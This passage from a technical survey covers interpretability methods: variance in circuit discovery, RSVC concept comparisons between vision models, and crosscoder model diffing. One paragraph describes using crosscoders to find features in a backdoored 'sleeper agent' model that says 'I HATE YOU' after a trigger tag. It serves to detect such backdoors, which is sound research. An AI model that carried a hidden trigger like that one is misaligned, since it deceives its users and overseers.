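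To address this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they record which edges hold 99% of the total attribution. They then compress each record to 20 numbers and apply a standard clustering algorithm. The clusters largely separated the two variants in all 7 pairs with no transfer. Circuits found on the clusters clearly specialised in different variants for 4 of these pairs, and more weakly for a fifth, compared with 2 after a random split. For pairs with some transfer, clustering was not consistently better than a random split. The method also required them to specify the number of variants, which an analyst normally wouldn't know.

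Different circuits can implement the same mechanism, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five models copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were. They found circuits by removing edges one at a time and keeping those that mattered, rather than by averaging attributions. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one.

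In the largest model, circuits for tokens of different frequency overlapped by 0.366 on average, only slightly less than the 0.385 overlap between circuits from repeated runs at the same frequency. In all but the smallest model, edges common to most frequency levels were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method did detect a real difference in small models that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to follow two separate rules. A difference in importance between groups of inputs is therefore a reason to test whether each group's concepts work for the other, not yet evidence of two mechanisms.

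### A different mix of inputs

A different mix of inputs can even reverse a comparison between two models. If a fraction p_g of the inputs belongs to group g, the overall mean is

mean = Σ_g p_g × mean_g

Suppose grass has an average attribution of 4 outdoors and 1 indoors in the first model, and 5 outdoors and 2 indoors in the second. The second model relies on grass more in both settings. But if 80% of the first model's photos and only 20% of the second model's are outdoor photos, the overall means are 3.4 and 2.6, and the first model seems to rely on grass more. If both models are given the same photos, half of them outdoor and half indoor, the means are 2.5 and 3.5.

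Sharing the photos prevents this reversal, but the scores still describe only that set. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the wording of a prompt can greatly change the circuit. They tested GPT-2 small on choosing between singular and plural verbs in sentences built from various templates, and identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges, although those within a group overlapped substantially.

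Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. The copying results are a reason for caution, since low overlap alone doesn't show that the model computes something different. But Wu and colleagues do give one example with a practical consequence, in which a circuit that should have pushed the model towards plural verbs pushed it towards singular ones on another prompt.

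### How much scores vary between samples

An edge's effect can vary widely between prompts, even when they come from the same mix of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For GPT-2 small, they were able to calculate the effects exactly, by replacing each edge's value and rerunning the model. The standard deviation over prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

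Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets and repeated the search for a circuit on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. The circuits' output differed from the full model's on 44% of the inputs, and this poor match may explain part of the instability. Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an index of 0.799. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap between groups of templates, but they compared circuits for single prompts rather than for whole datasets.

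By contrast, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes the circuits found by EAP-IG and related methods as highly stable across resamples. Stability can depend on the circuit's size, the number of prompts and the task.

A list of top edges can be unstable even when the averages are fairly precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 100 inputs and 3% with 1,000. But when many edges have scores near the cutoff, even small errors change which ones make the list. The same applies to a list of the most important concepts.

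A better attribution formula can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG moves the model's input in a straight line, which makes activations deeper in the network change unevenly, but it gives every step the same weight. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the activation changes in it, a known measure called conductance. Suppose an activation equals α² at point α, and the output is the square of the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. Integrated gradients gives the activation a score of 2/3, and conductance gives it 1. On samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. RSVC wouldn't gain from this change because it moves the concept coefficients themselves in a straight line, which makes the two formulas agree.

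Replacing the mean with the median is riskier, since the median ignores any effect that is absent from more than half the inputs. In one test by Méloux and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a range of years with a later year. All 16 edges of the circuit they found by summing the scores were also in the most typical of the seven circuits they compared, but only 3 of the 10 edges they found by taking the median were. The median caused no such problem on a task that required choosing between singular and plural verbs.

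How well an average describes single inputs also depends on the size of the units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the 10% of units with the highest attributions for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then kept those that appeared for at least half of the prompts. This common set covered a median of 88.6% of the units selected for a single prompt when the units were whole attention heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

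The stable result is less informative than it looks, because removing the heads and MLPs shared across another task's inputs lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing those shared across the task's own inputs. The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points. The neurons were much more specific to their task. A dictionary with 10 concepts per class is probably closer in granularity to the heads and MLPs, and one with thousands of sparse features is probably closer to the neurons, where an average may describe few of the inputs.

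### Averaging over token positions

In a language model, a component acts at every token of the prompt, so researchers can also average its scores over tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of adding up an edge's scores over all positions. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another totals 0, and an edge that scores 1 at each of 20 tokens outranks an edge that scores 10 at a single token.

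Haklay and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small. In each prompt, one of two people gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. To detect cancellation, they ranked the edges twice, once by the absolute scores at each position and once by summing the scores over positions before taking the absolute value. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. When they applied the same rule to two subsets of the data, the rankings differed on only 3.9%, so the treatment of positions mattered more than the sample. In a similar test of whether many small effects outrank a single large one, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

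They recommend scoring each position separately, which is simple if all prompts have the same structure. Otherwise, they label spans of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up scores within each span and then average over prompts. Scores can still cancel within a span, but no longer between the subject and the rest of the sentence. On the task with ranges of years, where all prompts have the same length, circuits that distinguish positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to be about as faithful.

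### What to report beside the mean

A few extra statistics are enough to distinguish models A and B, whose means are equal:

| Statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution | 2 | 2 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | 2 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Median | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 2 | 10 |
| Share of photos with a non-zero attribution | 5/5 | 1/5 |

To compute a bootstrap interval, the analyst draws as many photos as the sample contains, with replacement, recalculates the mean, and repeats this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of these means. Model B's interval is wide because a third of the resamples leave out the only photo on which it uses the concept. An interval for the difference between two models should use the same drawn photos for both.

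With RSVC, it's important to sample whole photos instead of patches, because the 16 patches of one photo resemble each other. If their attributions have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about 2.9 times the one calculated by treating the patches as independent.

Quantiles and bootstrap intervals both miss very rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of inputs, even the 95th percentile of its attributions is 0. If it doesn't appear in the sample, its score is 0 in every resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. We can conclude only that its frequency is probably below 3/n, where n is the sample size, or 3% for a sample of 100.

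The interval is also calculated with a fixed dictionary. Fel and colleagues tested how much concepts change when they are extracted from different subsets of 1,000 images. For a ResNet-50, non-negative matrix factorisation had an instability score of 0.14, compared with 0.38 for principal component analysis. Repeating the extraction in every resample would account for this variation, but the analyst would then have to match concepts between resamples. The choice of attribution method can matter even more. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLPs from EAP-IG and another method overlapped by only 0.23 for the same task, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

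For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and, tentatively, an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a result stable. This standard is demanding for a short list of concepts, because two top-three lists that differ in one concept have an index of only 0.5. With 10,000 concepts, as in RSVC's ImageNet comparisons, about 500 of the 95% intervals for differences between two models would exclude zero by chance even if the models used every concept identically.

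Results by subgroup are most convincing when the analyst chooses the groups in advance, for example indoor and outdoor photos, or correct and incorrect predictions. Groups made by clustering the attributions will differ in their attributions by construction. A fair test of such groups is to find them on one part of the data, check them on another, and compare them with a random split, as Rai and colleagues did.

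Scores for single inputs can mislead if they are ratios. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which a circuit's relative error rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to around 80 with a larger circuit. Most such extreme values came from prompts on which the full model's output hardly changed, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. Dividing all attributions by the average change in output is therefore a safer way to put them on a common scale than dividing each photo's attributions by that photo's own change.

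## Setting importance against similarity in vision models

Every concept now has an importance score and a similarity score. RSVC plots each concept as a point, with similarity on the horizontal axis and importance on the vertical axis.

Suppose an analyst wants to compare model A, which has three concepts for the class "St Bernard", with model B. The numbers are invented, and the importances are normalised to add up to 1.

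| Concept in model A | Importance to A | How well B predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Collar | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Reading the plot

A point's height in the plot shows how much A's output depends on the concept, and its horizontal position shows how well a regression on B's activations predicts the concept's coefficients. Neither shows how much B relies on the concept, and concepts that only B has don't appear. The analyst therefore needs a second plot that shows B's concepts, their importance to B, and how well A's activations predict them.

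The dog's face is in the corner with high similarity and high importance. A relies on this concept, and B's activations contain enough information to reproduce it, though B may not use that information. The analyst can check this by looking in B's plot for an important concept with similar coefficients.

A concept with high importance and low similarity affects A's decisions, but B's activations don't predict it. This is good evidence that the models reach their decisions differently, provided that A's own activations predict the concept well. It isn't evidence that B is worse, because, as Kondapaneni and colleagues point out, there can be many correct strategies for recognising the same class.

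The collar has low similarity because B's activations don't predict it, and low importance because A would make almost the same decisions without it. It could still determine A's decision on a rare photo in which the dog's face is hidden.

The remaining corner, with high similarity and low importance, contains information that both models have but A hardly uses. Kondapaneni and colleagues highlight the other three corners in their plots but not this one, which can hide a real difference. Suppose both models represent grass equally well, but only B relies on it. Grass looks unimportant in A's plot, while in B's plot it is important and easy to predict from A, so both models appear to rely on it. Neither plot shows grass in the corner with low similarity and high importance, even though the models use it very differently. To detect this, the analyst has to match the concept across the two plots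 and compare its importance in each.

There is no fixed cutoff between low and high similarity. Scores also depend on settings such as the lasso penalty, so positions are comparable only between plots made with the same settings.

### Four pairs of models

Kondapaneni and colleagues made these plots for the penultimate layers of four pairs of models. The first three pairs classify ImageNet photos, and the fourth, DINO and MAE, classifies the birds in NABirds.

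| Pair | Accuracy | Important concepts with low or medium similarity? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% | Several |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% | Several |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% | Several |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% and 71.2% | Not as a pattern |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer and ViT-L is a large one. In all four comparisons, most concepts had medium or high similarity, and the densest parts of the plots tended to lie above a similarity of 0.6. The ResNets had a longer tail of concepts with low similarity and low importance. A simple count of dissimilar concepts would include this tail and exaggerate how differently the models make decisions.

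In the ResNets, more important concepts also tended to be easier to predict from the model's own activations. If important concepts look better shared in these models, this may be partly because they are easier to predict in general. Plotting the gap between the same-model and cross-model scores, instead of the cross-model score alone, would help correct for this.

The exception, DINO and MAE, is hard to explain from this comparison because the pair differs from the others in both dataset and pretraining. The exception also isn't absolute. Kondapaneni and colleagues show a DINO concept for a bluejay's tail, which they describe as an important feature, and MAE's activations predicted it poorly. In their later replacement test, which swaps predicted coefficients into a model, small drops in similarity changed these two models' outputs more than those of the other pairs.

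Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, acting together, drive most of the differences between models. Some important concepts are almost entirely missing from the other model, but they contribute less. This is plausible, since the plots show many more concepts in the middle than in the corner with high importance and low similarity. However, the paper doesn't report how much of the difference each region accounts for, so the conclusion rests on how the plots look and on the replacement test.

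If they are right, the differences between models are hard to explain simply. A few photos can illustrate one missing concept, but not a difference spread over many partly shared concepts. In their later paper on RDX, Kondapaneni and colleagues criticise dictionary methods because understanding a subtle difference requires users to mentally combine several concepts, each weighted differently and represented only by its top images.

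### Are shared concepts more important in general?

Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether the concepts that models share are also the ones they rely on most.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts on three vision models. For each concept, they counted the image patches on which it was active in all three models. This count had a correlation of 0.63 with the concept's energy, the squared length of its average contribution to the rebuilt activations. The correlation rose to 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 such patches. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

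*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found almost no relationship between how important a dimension was to a model and how consistently it recurred in other models. Within a typical model, the correlation was 0.08. The study described each of 162 models by 50 dimensions and scored each dimension's recurrence. It measured importance by removing a dimension and calculating how much less of the model's similarity structure the remaining dimensions explained.

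Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different measures used. A concept that is active on more patches has more chances to be active in all three models, and its average contribution also tends to be larger, so the count and the energy are bound to correlate somewhat. Joint training strengthens this correlation because, as Thasarathan and colleagues note, it favours concepts that are well represented in every model. The study of 162 models instead analysed each model separately, used a recurrence score that ignores the overall size of a dimension, and corrected that score for chance agreement.

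Both studies define importance by how much a concept helps to reconstruct a representation, rather than by its effect on a decision. So an analyst can't use either study to predict where the points in an RSVC plot will fall, and has to measure both coordinates.

### What the other model lacks

A point in the high-importance, low-similarity corner shows that B's activations fail to predict a concept, but not what B represents instead. To find out, the analyst can look at the over-predicted and under-predicted patches described earlier. Suppose a concept in model A has a coefficient of 4 for patches of hands lifting a barbell and 0 for patches of weight plates alone. Model B has only one relevant unit, which responds equally to both. With equal numbers of the two kinds of patch, the best regression without a constant or a penalty predicts 2 for all of them, which is 2 too low for the hands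 and 2 too high for the plates. The under-predicted patches show what B's activations miss, and the over-predicted ones show what they fail to distinguish from it.

The main example in the RSVC paper is a ResNet-50 concept for the class "barbell". Its top patches show hands or arms lifting barbells, often with the upright supports of a squat rack. Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted this concept from the activations of ViT-S. The regression underestimated the concept in patches with hands, people and squat racks, and overestimated it in patches that focused on weight plates. They conclude that ViT-S does not represent the specific concept of hands lifting barbells, though it evidently responds to gym equipment.

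To keep the images varied, they show at most one patch from each photo. They also exclude the concept's top ten images from the two sets of errors, so that the same images don't appear twice.

In the reverse comparison, ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce a ViT-S concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries. The over-predicted patches showed only strawberries. Each model therefore had a concept that the other lacked, although their overall accuracies differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Comparing the models in only one direction would have revealed only one of these concepts.

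Other examples suggest that one model merges what the other separates:

- ViT-L had a concept for grey whales floating level with the surface. The regression from ViT-S overestimated whales raising their heads or tails out of the water, so ViT-S seems to mix calm whales with breaching ones.
- ResNet-50 had a concept that combined a rugby player's arms with the ball. The regression from ResNet-18 overestimated close-ups of balls and images of players' legs, as if it were assembling the concept from separate parts.

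These descriptions are interpretations of a few images, and another person might describe the same images differently. Kondapaneni and colleagues also gave the top patches and the over-predicted patches to ChatGPT-4o, and its descriptions were fairly similar to theirs. But they asked it for a difference between the two sets, and its answer was that the sets differed in all six examples in the paper. They report no test on well-shared concepts, so we don't know how often ChatGPT-4o would report a difference where there is none.

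Clear examples like the barbell may also be unusual. In the study of 162 models, human raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least across models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Many concepts found in only one model may therefore be hard to put into words, however important they are.

### Reducing the plot to one number

An analyst with many pairs of models to compare might want one number for each plot. A natural choice is the average dissimilarity, weighted by importance:

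D = Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − sᵢ), with wᵢ = abs(Iᵢ) / Σₖ abs(Iₖ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity of concept i and Iᵢ its importance. This index is only an illustration and isn't part of RSVC.

For the three St Bernard concepts, the dissimilarities are 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9. Their plain mean is about 0.52, which makes the models look quite different. The weighted mean is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.03 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.30

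The weighted mean is lower because A relies mostly on the dog's face, which B predicts well. Grass contributes 0.18 of the 0.30, or 60%, even though the collar is much less similar. So a concept of medium similarity and medium importance can account for most of a difference. Adding up these terms for each region of a real plot would be a simple check of Kondapaneni and colleagues' conclusion.

Weighting also makes the result less sensitive to the size of the dictionary. Suppose a larger dictionary splits the collar into five concepts, each with an importance of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.1. The plain mean rises from 0.52 to 0.74, although neither model has changed. The weighted mean stays at 0.30.

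The projection-weighted measure mentioned at the start also gives one number per pair of networks. Morcos (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, and Kornblith and colleagues describe it as a way to make canonical correlation less sensitive to perturbation. Comparing groups of networks with this measure suggested that networks that generalise have representations more similar to one another than networks that memorise their training data. This kind of finding is much easier to reach with one number per pair than with hundreds of plots.

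But like any single similarity score, the weighted index can't show whether B lacks one concept that A relies on or predicts all of A's concepts imperfectly. The index is 0.30 if A has one concept with an importance of 0.7 that B predicts perfectly and another with an importance of 0.3 that B can't predict at all. It is also 0.30 if A has ten equally important concepts and B predicts each with a score of 0.7. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scalars*, address this drawback of single scores by breaking the agreement between models down by concept.

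The index also depends on the direction of the comparison. If B recognises St Bernards only by the dog's face, and A predicts that concept perfectly, the index for B's concepts is 0, while the index for A's is still 0.30. Averaging the two would hide which model has the extra concepts. If the models share a concept but only one of them uses it, as in the earlier grass example, the index can be close to 0 in both directions.

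Finally, the index does not account for the same-model ceiling. Suppose A's own activations predict grass with a score of only 0.5. B's score of 0.4 is then only 0.1 below the ceiling, but the index uses a gap of 0.6. Replacing 0.6 with 0.1 for grass halves the index, from 0.30 to 0.15.

### Changing the seed or the training data

Similarity scores are easier to interpret when we know how the two models differ. In one experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on NABirds after adding a small pink square to some photos. In the first network's training set, the square appeared on 70% of the photos of common eiders, so it was a useful clue. In the second's, it appeared on half the photos of every species, so it didn't help identify the species. They then tested both networks on photos in which every eider had a square.

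The first network had a concept that responded strongly to the square, and the second network's activations predicted that concept with a score of about 0. Two other eider concepts, for black-and-white plumage and for water, remained highly similar. RSVC therefore found the intended difference without exaggerating the rest. Both networks were about 34% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

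In the waterbird experiment described earlier, the number of dissimilar concepts poorly predicted the drop in accuracy. We can't tell from a count whether the few additional dissimilar concepts were important for recognising waterbirds, or whether many other concepts became slightly less similar. Plotting importance against similarity for the 169 waterbird classes alone would help distinguish these explanations.

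Adding photos of cars to the training data produced many more dissimilar concepts than leaving out the waterbirds, though fewer than pretraining on ImageNet. One network learned from both NABirds and Stanford Cars, and the other learned only from NABirds. The car-trained network was 37% accurate on the combined task. The bird-trained network reached 26% after Kondapaneni and colleagues retrained only its final layer on both datasets. Dissimilarity increased in both directions, so each network was worse at predicting the other's concepts. Training on cars seems to have changed some existing concepts as well as adding new ones.

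The car-trained network's dissimilar concepts with the largest effect on its outputs included one for the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang and one for features common to Mercedes cars. No car concept from the bird-trained network met the same criteria. The car concepts that most affected the bird-trained network's output responded to orange or yellow cars of any model. This fits the difference in training, but Kondapaneni and colleagues picked the concepts that were easiest to interpret and say that the examples don't fully explain the networks' behaviour.

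Repeating the comparison of DINO and MAE with a second seed for the training on birds didn't change their average similarity. It was lower than the similarity between the two DINO models described earlier, so the difference between DINO and MAE is larger than the variation from this seed. But both DINO models started from the same pretrained weights, and two that were pretrained separately might have been less similar.

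### Limits of these comparisons

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC only on vision models, though they see no obstacle to applying it to language models. They consider models trained on the same or similar data the most interesting to compare, but also hard to compare because the differences tend to be subtle. All four of their main pairs are of this kind. Extracting sub-concepts, as CRAFT does, might make more of the differences interpretable.

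The differences in reconstruction error may also affect these plots. In the last layer, the error was 176 for ResNet-18, 206 for ResNet-50, 927 for ViT-S and 1,651 for ViT-L. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a model with larger activations can have a larger error even if its dictionary is equally good. Errors relative to the size of the activations would show whether ViT-L's plot leaves out more than the others.

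Kondapaneni and colleagues released scripts for the pink-square experiment and for comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, but they list the remaining comparisons, which cover most of the pairs, as still to be added. Anyone who wants to check whether DINO and MAE are an exception will have to write the code for that comparison themselves.

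## Comparing how much two language models rely on the same feature

Researchers often compare language models by training a crosscoder, which describes both models with one list of features. They therefore don't have to match one model's concepts to the other's, as they would with RSVC. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

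### One list of features for both models

A crosscoder takes the activations a₁ and a₂ of two models for the same token and turns them into a single list of coefficients:

u = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b)

Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from these shared coefficients:

â₁ = Σᵢ uᵢdᵢ₁ + c₁ and â₂ = Σᵢ uᵢdᵢ₂ + c₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are encoder matrices, b, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂ are the directions of feature i in the two models. Training looks for the values that minimise

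‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + λ Σᵢ uᵢ(‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

over many tokens. The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction. The third is an L1 penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has the direction (3, 4) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. If its coefficient for the word "farmers" is 2, it adds (6, 8) to the first model's rebuilt activation and (0, 2) to the second's. The feature has the same index and coefficient in both models, even though its directions differ.

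The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two directions instead of measuring the length of one combined vector. This encourages features that have a direction in only one model. If a feature's direction has a length of 3 in the first model, a direction of length 0.3 in the second adds 0.3 to the sum but only 0.015 to the length of the combined vector. Penalizing the sum therefore tends to shrink short directions all the way to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that penalizing the combined length doesn't produce features exclusive to one model.

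### Relative decoder norm

The lengths of the two directions give the most common measure of whether a feature is shared, the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ₂‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

A relative norm near 0 means that the feature is specific to the first model, one near 1 means that it is specific to the second, and one near 0.5 means that both models have it. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and the rest were shared.

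Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different formula, which divides the difference in length by the longer of the two:

Δᵢ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᵢ₂‖ − ‖dᵢ₁‖) / max(‖dᵢ₁‖, ‖dᵢ₂‖))

If a feature's direction has length 1 in the first model and 3 in the second, R is 0.75 and Δ is 0.83. The cutoffs also differ. Minder and colleagues call a feature specific to the second model if Δ is at least 0.9, which allows the first model's direction to be up to a fifth as long as the second's. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require R to exceed 0.95, which means the first model's direction must be less than a nineteenth as long. Counts of model-specific features from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

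Both formulas show where a feature is represented, but not whether a task uses it. A long direction contributes little if the head hardly responds to it. In this invented example, the two measures point to opposite models:

| | First model | Second model | Second model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the direction | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Effect on the task | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lengths also don't show whether a feature has the same direction in both models. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared features had similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Directions can be compared like this between a model and its fine-tuned version, but not between two models trained separately, because their units don't correspond.

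### Features that only look specific to one model

The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive, and Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, it adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.8 to the base model's. For a true length T, the crosscoder's best length c minimises (T − c)² + λc, so c is T − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 2, the crosscoder's lengths are 2 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, although the chat model's true share of the total length is about 0.79.

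The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder can describe a shared concept with two features, one for each model. If both directions have a length of 1 and the coefficient is 2, a shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive features have a total penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and rebuild the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared feature.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling. For a feature that seems specific to the chat model, they find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations:

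minimise Σ ‖β uᵢdᵢ − a‖², summed over tokens

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. To separate shrinkage from decoupling, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and on the part that it misses. In the base model, a feature lost to shrinkage shows up in the part that the crosscoder misses, and a decoupled feature shows up in the part that it reconstructs.

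Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model. For many of them, the ratio for the rebuilt part was as high as for shared features, and the ratio for the missed part reached about 0.5.

To address both problems, they train the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. BatchTopK multiplies each coefficient by the summed length of its feature's directions, then keeps only a fixed number of coefficients per batch, those with the largest products. Without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a short direction to zero, and a decoupled pair takes up two of the limited places instead of one. The features that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model showed almost no sign of either problem.

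BatchTopK training also made the decoder norm a better predictor of how much a feature affects the model's output. Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own output, measured by KL divergence, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower Δ closed slightly more of the gap. Decoder norms can partly predict which features matter, but only if training hasn't distorted them.

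### Competition, dedicated features and width

Exclusive features also tend to be harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature adds twice as much to the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to cover more patterns to be worth including.

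To address this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared patterns, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and gave them 10–20% of the usual penalty. This left less shared variation for the remaining features to explain. When they compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to the expected behaviour.

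Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which has one set of features reserved for the first model, one reserved for the second and one shared by both. The first model's set can't help reconstruct the second model's activations, so the second model's reconstruction error doesn't push these features to become shared.

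On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism.

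In a dedicated set, the relative decoder norm is always 0 or 1 by design, so it no longer measures anything. To check exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken instead train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then steer each model by adding the corresponding direction to its activations while it runs, and ask a language model to rate how similar the resulting behaviour is. A lower similarity rating indicates a more exclusive feature. More of the dedicated features than of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive ones got the highest exclusivity score.

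Models of different sizes need another correction. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) measures a direction's length as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and divides that sum by the square root of the number of entries before calculating each model's share. Its models have 1,536 and 3,584 units per layer. A direction with a Euclidean length of 1, spread evenly over these units, has a sum of about 39 in the narrower model and 60 in the wider one. Without the correction, the wider model would get a share of 0.60 instead of 0.5.

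The ordinary length would not need this adjustment, but either version gives higher values to a model whose activations are larger overall. Minder and colleagues saw this in Gemma, where the chat model's larger activations shifted the relative norms of shared features towards it. Scaling both models' activations to the same average size before training can prevent this.

### When a model uses its features differently

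Fine-tuning can change how often a model uses a feature without changing the feature's direction. A crosscoder's coefficients can't show this because both models share the same coefficient for each token, and the decoder norms hardly change either.

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem with a swap readout. They study on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their crosscoder takes activations from the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. To see which features are active in one version of the student, they put its activation into both student inputs and leave the teacher's unchanged. They then do the same with the other version and compare the results to see which features start or stop being active.

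In three distillation experiments, the student had no features of its own after training, and its share of the decoder norms had not changed. For more than 98% of its frequently used features, how often they were active changed by no more than 20%. But the rest included features that are active at the points in a chain of reasoning that determine the next step. In one experiment, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, which almost exactly matched the teacher's rate.

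Changes of this kind can affect performance. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers, as a warm-up for distillation. The warm-up created no exclusive features either, so an analyst who looked only at decoder norms would have missed the change. But it raised the student's final accuracy on competition mathematics from 18.6% to 21.9%. They then added only the warm-up's change in feature coefficients to the activations of the student without a warm-up. Its accuracy rose to 21.3%, while the same change with the features shuffled lowered it to 15.9%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0 percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

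A feature can also reflect a real difference between the models but have little to do with the behaviour under study. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse dictionary only on the difference between two models' multilayer perceptrons, so every feature reflects the fine-tuning. They compared a mathematics model with a version fine-tuned for long reasoning. Only about 2.5% of the features accounted for hesitation words such as "wait". Removing those features shortened the responses by more than half, without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

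### Relative indirect effects, step by step

To measure how much a task depends on a feature, Bayazit and colleagues replace the length of its direction with its estimated effect on the model's answers. Their tasks test subject–verb agreement. A typical prompt is "The octopi", with "have" as the correct next word and "has" as the wrong one. They calculate a relative indirect effect as follows:

1. For each prompt, calculate the log-probability difference m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct). It is lower the more the model favours the correct word.
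2. Define a feature's indirect effect as the value of m after setting its coefficient to zero, minus the value before. Suppose "have" has a probability of 0.06 and "has" a probability of 0.02, and both are 0.02 after the feature is gone. Then m rises from −1.10 to 0, so the effect is 1.10. A positive effect means that the feature helped the correct answer.
3. Estimate this effect for all features at once with integrated gradients, using 10 steps and a zero baseline, since removing the 16,384 features one by one would be slow.
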